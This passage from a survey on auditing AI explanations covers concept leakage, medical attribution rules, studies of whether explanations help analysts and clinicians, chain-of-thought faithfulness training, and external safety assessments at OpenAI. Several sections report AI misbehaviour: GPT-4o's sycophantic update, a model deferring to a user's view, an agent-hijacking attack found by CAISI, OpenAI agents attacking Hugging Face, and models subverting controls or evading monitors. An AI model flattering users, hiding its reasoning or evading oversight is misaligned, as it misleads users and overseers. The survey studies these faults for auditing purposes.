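Balayan and colleagues report this as a relative gain of about 13.57% in explanation quality, with the mean rising from 0.5393 to 0.6125. The concept "suspicious items" accounted for more than half of the total gain across the twelve concepts they list. Four concepts got worse. Four ended below 0.5, which means the network tended to score them higher when the analysts had not chosen them. Three of these four describe legitimate behaviour, which the old rules rarely covered. Balayan and colleagues also suspect that the analysts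 understood some concepts differently, and suggest keeping only feedback on which several analysts agree.

The 13.57% figure measures agreement with three people, who made the right fraud decision 60% to 64% of the time in a small check. It does not measure how well the concepts explain the network's decisions, and Balayan and colleagues concede that a network with a concept layer does not necessarily use the concepts as experts understand them.

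JOEL's fraud decisions depend on its concept scores, so retraining the network on the analysts' feedback to correct its explanations can also change which orders it flags. A company that uses such a system should retest its fraud detection after every round of feedback.

### Hidden information in concept scores

Later researchers call the weakness that Balayan and colleagues conceded "leakage". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how networks often encode extra information about the input in their concept scores because it improves accuracy on the main task. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network that classifies people in photographs encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict "male".

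*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition. A concept score leaks information about the main task if

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

where *C*ᵢ is the true concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ is the network's score for it and *Y* is the correct answer to the main task. The quantity *I*, mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score leaks if it reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does.

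Suppose a fraud network gives a suspicious delivery address a score of 0.91 when the card also looks stolen and 0.88 when it does not. The final layer can use this difference to detect the stolen card. An analyst would see a high delivery score in both cases and might approve the explanation, although the outcome depended on whether the card looked stolen.

Leakage does not make the network less accurate, so ordinary performance tests miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes a direct measure. The measure ranks the concepts from least to most related to the correct answer, then compares how well the learned scores and the true concept labels predict that answer. If the learned scores do better, they contain information that the true labels do not.

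One partial remedy is to pass only "yes" or "no" for each concept to the final layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc limit on the information passed. In the fraud example, 0.91 and 0.88 both become "yes", which removes the hidden signal. Accuracy may fall because the extra information helped the network make predictions. The network could still send a signal by outputting "yes" where an analyst would say "no", but the analyst could notice that.

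JOEL passes graded scores to its final layer, which leaves it open to leakage. Engineers can test for this by changing only the card details and seeing whether the score for "suspicious delivery" moves.

### Fitting explanations to medical knowledge

Engineers can also keep a feature attribution and restrict what it may show. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, without changing the underlying network, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their explanations score individual factors, such as a blood glucose reading, and pairs of factors that act together.

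To compute the scores, software alters parts of a patient's record many times, runs the network on each version and looks for the scores that best reproduce its outputs. A panel of three experts examined the results. Working with the engineers, they turned their objections into medical rules, which the engineers added to the calculation. In simplified form, the software minimises

*L*(α) = *E*(α) + Σₖ λₖ *R*ₖ(α)

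where α stands for the scores, *E* measures how badly they reproduce the network's outputs, *R*ₖ measures how far they break medical rule *k*, and λₖ is the weight of that rule.

In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin was cut from 6 to 3 units, and blood glucose after lunch rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense. With the added rule, the explanation counted it as a reason to raise the dose.

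That correction is safe only if the original explanation was wrong about the network. Suppose the network really does lower the dose by 0.5 units in response to this combination. A faithful score would be −0.5. If *E* is (α + 0.5)² and the rule adds 4α² for negative scores, the minimum is at α = −0.1. The explanation then shows only a fifth of the real effect, which makes a dangerous fault in the dosing network harder to see. An input test on the network should therefore come before any such rule.

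He and colleagues also used medical knowledge to judge rival methods. They faulted SHAP, which computes Shapley values, because its scores for age had no significant association with the insulin dose, and they faulted another method for a similar lack of association involving kidney function. Those methods may have been wrong, or the network may have made little use of age or kidney function.

Three endocrinologists compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases without knowing which was which.

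| Measure | Original | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' most important factors that appear in the explanation's top ten | 58.6% | 80.6% |
| Items with a relevant factor | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Items with a relevant factor and the right direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| Items with a relevant factor, the right direction and a suitable size | 52.5% | 74.3% |

The blinding makes these gains more credible, but the endocrinologists compared the explanations with medical knowledge rather than with the network's behaviour, so the gains are only in plausibility.

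He and colleagues then tested whether the final explanations helped doctors. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the network's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The error is the average distance from the dose recommended by a panel of three specialists.

| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
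|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Dose only | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explained dose was significantly better than no help, mainly because it helped the four junior clinicians. But it was not significantly better than the dose alone. He and colleagues suggest that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, which goes beyond this result. Everyone also went through the rounds in the same order, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

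In a further ten cases, the researchers gave the clinicians faulty explanations without telling them. They made these by shuffling the scores among the factors, and experts checked that the results were medically implausible. The benefit of the system shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. This suggests that an explanation can do damage even when the recommended dose is unchanged. However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so the result does not show how much worse the doses became.

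### Whether explanations that people like improve decisions

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations by having three fraud analysts review online purchases in their normal work. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data and the model's risk score, or the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP; from LIME, which fits a simple model near one input; or from TreeInterpreter, which adds up each feature's contribution in a model made of decision trees.

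The analysts were most accurate but slowest when they had only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. They liked LIME's explanations least, probably because these varied little from case to case.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new transactions, under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of cases, its actual rate among reviewed purchases, instead of an artificial 50%. Analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The new study also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue:

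PDR = [Σ_blocked (β + δλ)*v* + Σ_missed α*v*] / Σ_legitimate (1 + λ)*v*

PDR is percent dollar regret, and *v* is the value of an order. The sums cover legitimate orders the analyst blocked, fraudulent orders the analyst missed, and all legitimate orders. β is the chance that blocking an order loses the sale, λ is the customer's expected future value as a multiple of *v*, and δ is the chance of losing that future value. α is the cost of missed fraud as a multiple of *v*.

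Suppose there are two legitimate orders, worth $100 and $900, with β = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and λ = 1. Blocking the smaller order costs 0.7 × $100 = $70 out of a possible $2,000, a regret of 3.5%. Blocking the larger one costs $630, a regret of 31.5%, even though both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount.

With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods led to better decisions than the score alone. The earlier benefit seems to have depended on the experiment's setup. The new result is also limited, because it comes from a few analysts at one retailer who saw mainly purchases the model was unsure about. It covers only decisions about single orders, and an explanation that does not help with those might still help an auditor notice that the model relies on a faulty feature.

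Another experiment showed more clearly that people can like explanations that don't help them. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study of how to match papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. Participants did a simplified version of the task, matching a summary to one of several articles. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people without them. In one example, the methods failed to highlight a mention of rising river levels, the detail that distinguished the correct article.

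The researchers then designed highlights for this task that marked similar passages in the two texts. These highlights did improve decisions, but they contained no information about the model. A company might reasonably show them to its staff but would still need explanations of the model for its audits.

Chen and Talwalkar also describe a cheaper way to screen explanations before asking experts to try them. Engineers train a second model to make the expert's decision from the same information the expert would see, with and without the explanation. If the explanation does not improve the model's accuracy, it probably contains little that would help the expert. At Feedzai, this method gave the same negative result as the test with analysts. The second model does not imitate how people think, so experts still need to test any explanation that passes.

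### Training language models to explain themselves

Engineers can train a language model's explanations directly. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets an observer predict what the model will do when the question changes. Rewarding approval instead would be risky, because a model can earn approval with an inaccurate explanation.

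One test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful uses a multiple-choice question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion. The model answers the question with and without the cue. A second language model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer to it, and predicts what the first model answers without the cue. If the prediction is correct, the reasoning counts as faithful.

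If the simulator's prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, making up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Each example's weight depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The process runs for up to six rounds.

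The main measure for cues is

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator labels as cue-driven, and specificity is the share of other answers that it labels as not cue-driven. A simulator that labelled every answer as cue-driven would have perfect recall but zero specificity, so its G-mean would be zero.

On four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, training raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting the model to reason faithfully worked far less well. On general-knowledge questions with kinds of cue not used in training, the G-mean reached 81% with the rewriting step and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone.

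The method still allows the model to follow the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion, then argued that the act was minor and answered "no". After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but said it would go along with her view and again answered "no". An auditor can now see from the reasoning that the model deferred to the user, and engineers can work on correcting that deference.

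The gains were much smaller for more general changes to a question, such as asking about the least likely option instead of the most likely one. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four sets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from more informative reasoning. Training on cues did not carry over to these changes.

The method also worked poorly on cues that count against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For a different model, Qwen3-235B, G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on such cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favour an answer. Training usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points. Hase and Potts admit that their cues are somewhat artificial, so a bank could not assume that the same training would make a model disclose a bias in its fraud alerts.

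*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a similar reward and shows by example how it differs from approval. A model might explain that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If that is true, the explanation lets an auditor predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer, even though a reviewer might reject the explanation because the policy is poor.

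*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from training models to explain unusual behaviour and mistakes. The study used five simulators of different strengths to test whether the explanations made the models more predictable. After training, the explanations helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because they made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the model's behaviour. Testing with a single simulator can therefore give a false impression of progress. Engineers should also test trained explanations with stronger simulators that were not used in training.

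## How audit findings reach the engineers

A fault stays in a system until someone who can fix it hears about it and can reproduce it. Suppose a dermatologist in the hospital's quarterly review writes "bright area on the ruler, medically irrelevant" beside a heatmap. The note has to go from the reviewer to whoever sorts the findings, then to an engineer, and finally to the people who approve a new release. It can get lost at any step or arrive with too little detail to act on.

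### What the record has to contain

The engineer first has to reproduce the heatmap. That requires the photograph, the version of the classifier that scored it, and the heatmap method with its settings. The settings matter because many methods depend on choices that the heatmap does not show. LIME draws random variations of an input, so a second run can give different scores. A Grad-CAM heatmap depends on the network layer it comes from.

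*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) sets out requirements for keeping such records. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the practice of deploying models and maintaining them in daily use. The requirements came partly from interviews and a workshop with companies in mining, paper production, electronics and similar industries. The system has to store every prediction a model makes. It has to record where and when the data was collected, the equipment used and any preprocessing, as well as the model's training data, architecture, software versions and test results. It also has to record which explanation methods ran on each model and keep the explanations for later review.

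Preprocessing is easy to forget. If software crops each photograph before the classifier receives it, a dermatologist who sees the full photograph may object to a ruler that was cropped out.

The requirements seem too weak in making it optional to record which data went into producing an explanation. Methods based on Shapley values often compare a case with a set of reference cases, and a different set gives different scores. An engineer who does not know which set was used cannot tell whether an explanation changed because the model changed.

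For the ruler, a usable record might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Photograph 20817, resized but not cropped | Shows that the ruler reached the classifier |
| Model | Version 3.2, melanoma 81% | Lets engineers rerun the case |
| Explanation | Grad-CAM, final convolutional layer | Lets them reproduce the heatmap |
| Observation | Bright area on the ruler, would not affect my diagnosis | Names the feature to test |
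| Similar cases | 11 others among 300 random photographs | Indicates how common the fault is |
| Owner and deadline | One named engineer, diagnosis within 14 days | Makes someone responsible |
| Result | Input test, repair, re-test, date of reply | Lets the reviewer and later auditors check the outcome |

Faubel and colleagues' requirements cover most of the upper half of this table. They do not include an owner, a deadline or a reply to the reviewer, so a company has to add these itself.

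Their architecture can also retrain a model automatically when its performance drops, so version 3.2 may no longer be in use when the engineer opens the record. In that case, the engineer should run the same photographs through the current version before deciding whether the finding is out of date.

When Faubel and colleagues published the design, the companies had built only parts of it. In the version open to outsiders, the feedback component was a prototype that did not yet accept comments on explanations. The design is a useful checklist, but nobody had shown that using it led to faster repairs.

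### Sorting findings and setting deadlines

Twelve notes about rulers describe one fault, so the person who sorts the findings should merge them and keep all twelve cases attached. That person also arranges the input test, which shows whether the merged note should go to the engineers who train the classifier, the engineers who maintain the heatmap method, or the dermatologists who wrote the review criteria. Sorting findings takes some knowledge of both medicine and machine learning, so a hospital may need two people to do it together.

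*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch. The staff set the scope, map the people involved, collect documents about the data and the model, and test the system. In a final stage, called reflection, auditors and engineers weigh the test results and draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The same stages suit recurring audits, although a system already in use may be doing harm while the staff work through them.

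To rank risks, Raji and colleagues borrow failure modes and effects analysis from safety engineering. Engineers list the ways a system can fail and rate each one. A common version multiplies three ratings from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and how hard the failure is to detect:

priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

If false alarms from rulers rate 4 for severity, 6 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection, their priority is the product, 72. A fault that hides melanomas on dark skin might be rarer but more dangerous and harder to notice. With ratings of 9, 2 and 8, its priority would be 144, so the engineers would start with it. But the formula is crude. A fatal failure that is rare and fairly visible, rated 10, 1 and 5, scores only 50, so the hospital should treat the most severe faults as urgent whatever their score.

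Internal auditors share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer whose bonus depends on a release date has a reason to rate a finding as minor. It helps if someone outside the engineering team rates each finding and decides when to close it.

The deadline should depend on how much harm the fault does in the meantime. Suppose the hospital photographs 40 harmless moles a week beside a ruler, and the ruler causes 12 false alarms. If the finding waits 13 weeks for the next review, 156 patients receive a needless warning. Retraining may well take that long, but within days the hospital can ask staff to photograph moles without a ruler, or have software crop it out. A sensible schedule therefore sets separate dates for a temporary measure, the diagnosis and the repair.

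Before the release, engineers repeat the input test on the original twelve cases and on new photographs not used in the repair. They can then run the new version in shadow mode, where it scores real patients' photographs but doctors still see only the old version's results. A canary release sends a small share of cases to the new version first. The architecture of Faubel and colleagues should support both methods.

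The reviewer then gets a reply with the test results and either the engineers' changes or their reason for making none. A dermatologist who learns that the classifier did not use the ruler, and that the heatmap was wrong, can describe the next case more precisely. The dermatologist can also object if the engineers have misunderstood the note.

When a hospital has bought its classifier, it has to send the finding to the manufacturer. The hospital can record the case and stop using rulers, but only the manufacturer can retrain the network. The purchase contract should therefore name someone at the manufacturer to receive findings and set a deadline for a reply. It should also give the hospital enough detail about the heatmap method to reproduce the heatmaps.

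### Who uses explanations at work

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, including researchers from the non-profit Partnership on AI, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations to study how companies use explanations (*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, 2020). Most of the deployments they heard about served machine learning engineers who were debugging a model, and few served the people affected by the model's decisions.

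This helps an audit because the engineers who receive a finding probably know how to read a heatmap. But an engineer who debugs alone can recognise only faults that take no medical training to spot. The interviews also predate the spread of chatbots that give any user an explanation on request, so the mix of people who use explanations has probably changed.

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts, mostly in Thailand, about software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists, who had used such software daily for four years, said it mistook nipple shadows, heart monitor leads and parts of bones for disease. They recognised these errors at once, but considered a direct way to report them indispensable because the same mistakes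 kept coming back.

Radiologists wanted a quick way to report whether a result was right or wrong while reading the image, with the option to add the location and a comment. The AI experts thought that a verdict alone was of little use for improving a model, and they also wanted to know the type of error, the part of the body and the likely cause. But they warned that doctors would stop using any form that slowed them down, and one pointed out that an extra click per case adds up to a hundred clicks over a hundred cases.

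The radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day. A form that took 20 seconds per image would take each of them about ten minutes a day, while a two-second click would take one minute. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose three buttons, "Agree", "Uncertain" and "Disagree", with an optional comment. They did not test this compromise, though it seems reasonable. Only one of the ten AI experts worked for a company, so the interviews provide little evidence of what manufacturers do with the reports they receive.

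The buttons also make explanations hard to audit, because an engineer can't tell whether a radiologist who clicks "Disagree" means that there is no pneumonia or that there is pneumonia but the heatmap marks the wrong lung. A second question, on whether the marked area supports the diagnosis, could appear only after a disagreement and in a small random share of the other cases. The random cases matter because a heatmap can show that the model reached a correct diagnosis through a shortcut, which a busy doctor has little reason to report.

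Everyday reports cannot replace the audit's random sample, because doctors report only what they notice. But a sudden increase in reports is a good reason to hold the next audit early.

### An expert warning that did not stop a release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, despite a warning from its own testers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of the release. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans.

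Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talked with the model as a last check reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they spoke mainly of tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company gave the favourable figures more weight than the experts' impression and launched the model.

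OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company called the launch a mistake and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the figures look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' hands-on impressions, add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early. These are the company's own statements, and they do not show how it has handled later warnings.

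The testers were judging answers, not explanations such as heatmaps, but an audit of explanations can fail in the same way. Engineers will discount "these heatmaps look odd" when a table shows that accuracy has risen by two points. The remedy is to assign someone to turn the impression into a test by a set deadline, and to hold the release until they have done so. At OpenAI, someone could have written 200 questions in which the user states something false, then counted how often the old and new versions each agreed with the user.

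A second case from the same year shows how quickly a company can respond to a precise finding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. The testers at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that worked about half the time. It would have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

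CAISI's attack either worked or failed, so the engineers could see the fault and later confirm that it was gone. The GPT-4o testers had no comparable pass-or-fail result. The type of repair also explains part of the difference, since programmers can often patch software in hours, whereas changing a model's behaviour usually takes further training. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, sent more than a dozen reports and met the company weekly. According to TMCnet, the resulting changes ranged from stricter policy enforcement to retraining.

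### Outside assessors at OpenAI

An outside auditor does not depend on the company for a salary or promotion, but has to negotiate for access and the right to publish. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing the final version comes too late, because a model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model cannot examine.

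This argument arose from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after its rival Anthropic had announced such a programme. On 16 November OpenAI presented agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the terms as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, with details from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from a point during its training.

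| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, reasoning traces, monitoring records, approved employees |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records for that run |
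| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation's announcement. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment, and a second of about eight weeks is intended for early 2027.

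Apollo Research has the most detailed publication terms. It will write two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

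These terms improve on an earlier arrangement. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, signed a confidentiality agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of its report, so readers at least knew the company could have objected.

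The other agreements make less information public. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work proceeds, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This arrangement is good for repairing a model because the people who read the findings can act on them the same day, but it does much less to help outsiders judge whether OpenAI acted.

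Companies usually want time to repair a fault before anyone announces it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI included such a period among its principles for assessors. Security researchers often accept the same condition because an early announcement helps attackers. Announcing a biased explanation or a missed shortcut rarely does, so a long delay mainly protects the company. A fixed limit is fairer to the people the system affects.

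### The dispute over access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have very narrow access to OpenAI and that only two of them seem free to talk to employees. She considers these conversations essential because employees know what an outsider has overlooked. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo Research without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

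The other complaint is about the assessments' scope. thezvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety rules and commitments. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine argues that no investigation is independent if the company being investigated has final approval over so much of it.

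Mother Jones also reports that outsiders had little time after the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Access to more records would not have solved this without more time to read them.

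OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request a formal statement about something they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, says assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI's protocols also include procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

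Both sides may be right about different things. Apollo Research can examine training data and reasoning traces that outsiders rarely see, and this access helps it answer the questions in its contract. But a predefined question limits what an auditor can find, which is why the dermatologists in DeGrave's audit also had a free-text field. An assessor who may speak only to selected people about selected claims has less chance of finding something unexpected.

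Dismissals at OpenAI have sharpened the dispute. The newsletter thezvi reports that the company recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The newsletter leaves open whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. All three researchers see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

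One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls hearing auditors negotiate with OpenAI that week over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a personal conflict with the company, and OpenAI has an interest in defending the dismissals and the programme. The effect on other employees is plausible, but no one has measured it. A company could reduce the fear by stating in writing what staff may tell an assessor and protecting anyone who stays within those limits.

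### Which assessments concern explanations

Most of this work is general safety testing. METR looks for unwanted behaviour, and Transluce checks whether OpenAI's tests would reveal it. CAISI looked for security holes. None of them asks whether an explanation shown to a user describes how the model reached its answer, which is the question in the hospital's audit.

Two of the agreements come closer to auditing explanations. Apollo Research will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers' controls. This tests the faithfulness of the chain of thought for only one dangerous kind of behaviour, so a good result would be little evidence about the more ordinary cues that models leave out of their reasoning. METR also had access to the raw chain of thought in its June evaluation.

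Goodfire studies the network's internals directly, so it could in principle find a direction like the ruler direction in the skin classifier and report it to the engineers during training. How the engineers should use such a signal is disputed, because a model trained against it might learn to evade the measurement. The assessors are specialists in AI, so for a model that gives medical or legal advice, they would still need doctors or lawyers to judge which of its stated reasons are sound.

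### Legal duties to respond

OpenAI's agreements are voluntary, and the company largely sets their terms. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, prescribes more of the process for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. A firm cannot audit a company if it has sold that company other services related to the audit in the previous twelve months.

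If the auditors' opinion is less than fully positive, they recommend specific measures. The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report explaining how it will carry out those measures. It may reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to address the fault. For example, a platform that receives its audit report on 1 March must adopt its implementation report by 1 April and publish both documents by 1 June.

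The company may remove confidential information from the public version, as OpenAI may from Apollo Research's reports. Under the Act, however, regulators receive the full text and the reasons for each removal, so they can check whether the company hid an embarrassing finding by claiming it was confidential.

Some of these audits cover explanations. The Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and to describe the main factors they use to recommend content. An auditor can compare the stated factors with what the system does, for instance by changing one factor and watching the recommendations. But the audit tests legal compliance, and a vague description of the factors may comply without helping an engineer. A platform can write a plan within one month but often can't finish a repair, so the published reasons and dates matter more than how quickly it first replies.

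In medicine, regulation can slow repairs. A manufacturer in the United States generally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a melanoma classifier may well be such a change. Since a 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

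Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan for modifying a device has three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, and it includes the results the new version must achieve. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The device must keep its intended use, and any modification outside the plan goes through the ordinary procedure.

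In the ruler case, the manufacturer might have planned to retrain the network on additional photographs whenever an audit confirms a shortcut. The protocol could require that the retrained network detect melanomas at least as well as before and that a ruler change the diagnosis in fewer than 2% of test images. The repair could then reach the hospital as soon as the network passed these tests. Replacing the network with one that computes its diagnosis from medical concepts would probably need a new application. The FDA expects specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, so it is unlikely to grant general permission to fix whatever auditors find.

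A change control plan lets the manufacturer make repairs but does not require it to look for faults or respond to the hospital. Any such requirement has to come from elsewhere, such as the FDA's separate rules on complaints and corrective action or the hospital's contract. If heatmaps are part of the device, the plan should also cover changes to the heatmap method. Otherwise, if an audit finds that the classifier is sound but its heatmaps are wrong, the faulty heatmaps might stay on the screen while the manufacturer works out whether it needs permission to replace them.

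## How explanations come to satisfy reviewers rather than describe the model

Suppose the hospital's classifier relies on the ruler in 10 of 100 photographs and on the lesion in the other 90. The engineers are comparing two heatmap methods. The first always highlights whatever the classifier relied on, so the dermatologists accept 90 of its heatmaps and reject the 10 that highlight a ruler. The second always highlights the lesion, and they accept all 100.

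| | Faithful method | Lesion-only method |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps accepted | 90 | 100 |
| Heatmaps that show what the classifier relied on | 100 | 90 |
| Ruler cases that reviewers can notice | 10 | 0 |

If the hospital chooses the explanation method with the higher approval rate, it will keep the one that shows only the lesion. The next auditors will find no faults, even though the ruler still causes false alarms. This can happen without anyone being careless, since the dermatologists were right that a ruler is no reason to suspect melanoma, and the engineers followed the approval rates.

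A larger trial makes the wrong choice more likely. With 20 random photographs, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none is a ruler case and the two methods tie. With 50 photographs, that chance falls to 0.5%.

An approval rate can also rise because the classifier has improved. If the engineers repair the classifier so that it relies on the ruler in only 2 of 100 photographs, the faithful method reaches 98% approval. A method that hides 8 of the 10 ruler cases reaches the same rate without any repair, so the approval rate alone does not show whether the classifier has improved.

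### What experts approve of

This arithmetic assumes that experts judge an explanation by the features it names. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), an early study of misleading explanations, tested something close to this with law students who had some knowledge of US bail decisions. In a preliminary survey, 47 students marked which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use and which it should ignore. The top facts to ignore were race and gender, and the top facts to use were earlier time in jail and earlier failure to appear in court.

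The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender, which the students did not want it to use, and neither of the facts they wanted. In the main study, 41 of the students were each randomly assigned to see either the classifier's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations. They then said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
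|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Leaving out the objectionable facts accounted for most of the difference in trust. Adding the welcome ones raised trust from 70% to 88% when the explanation omitted race and gender, but did almost nothing when it included them. In the hospital, this would mean that a heatmap gains more approval by omitting the ruler than by outlining the mole well.

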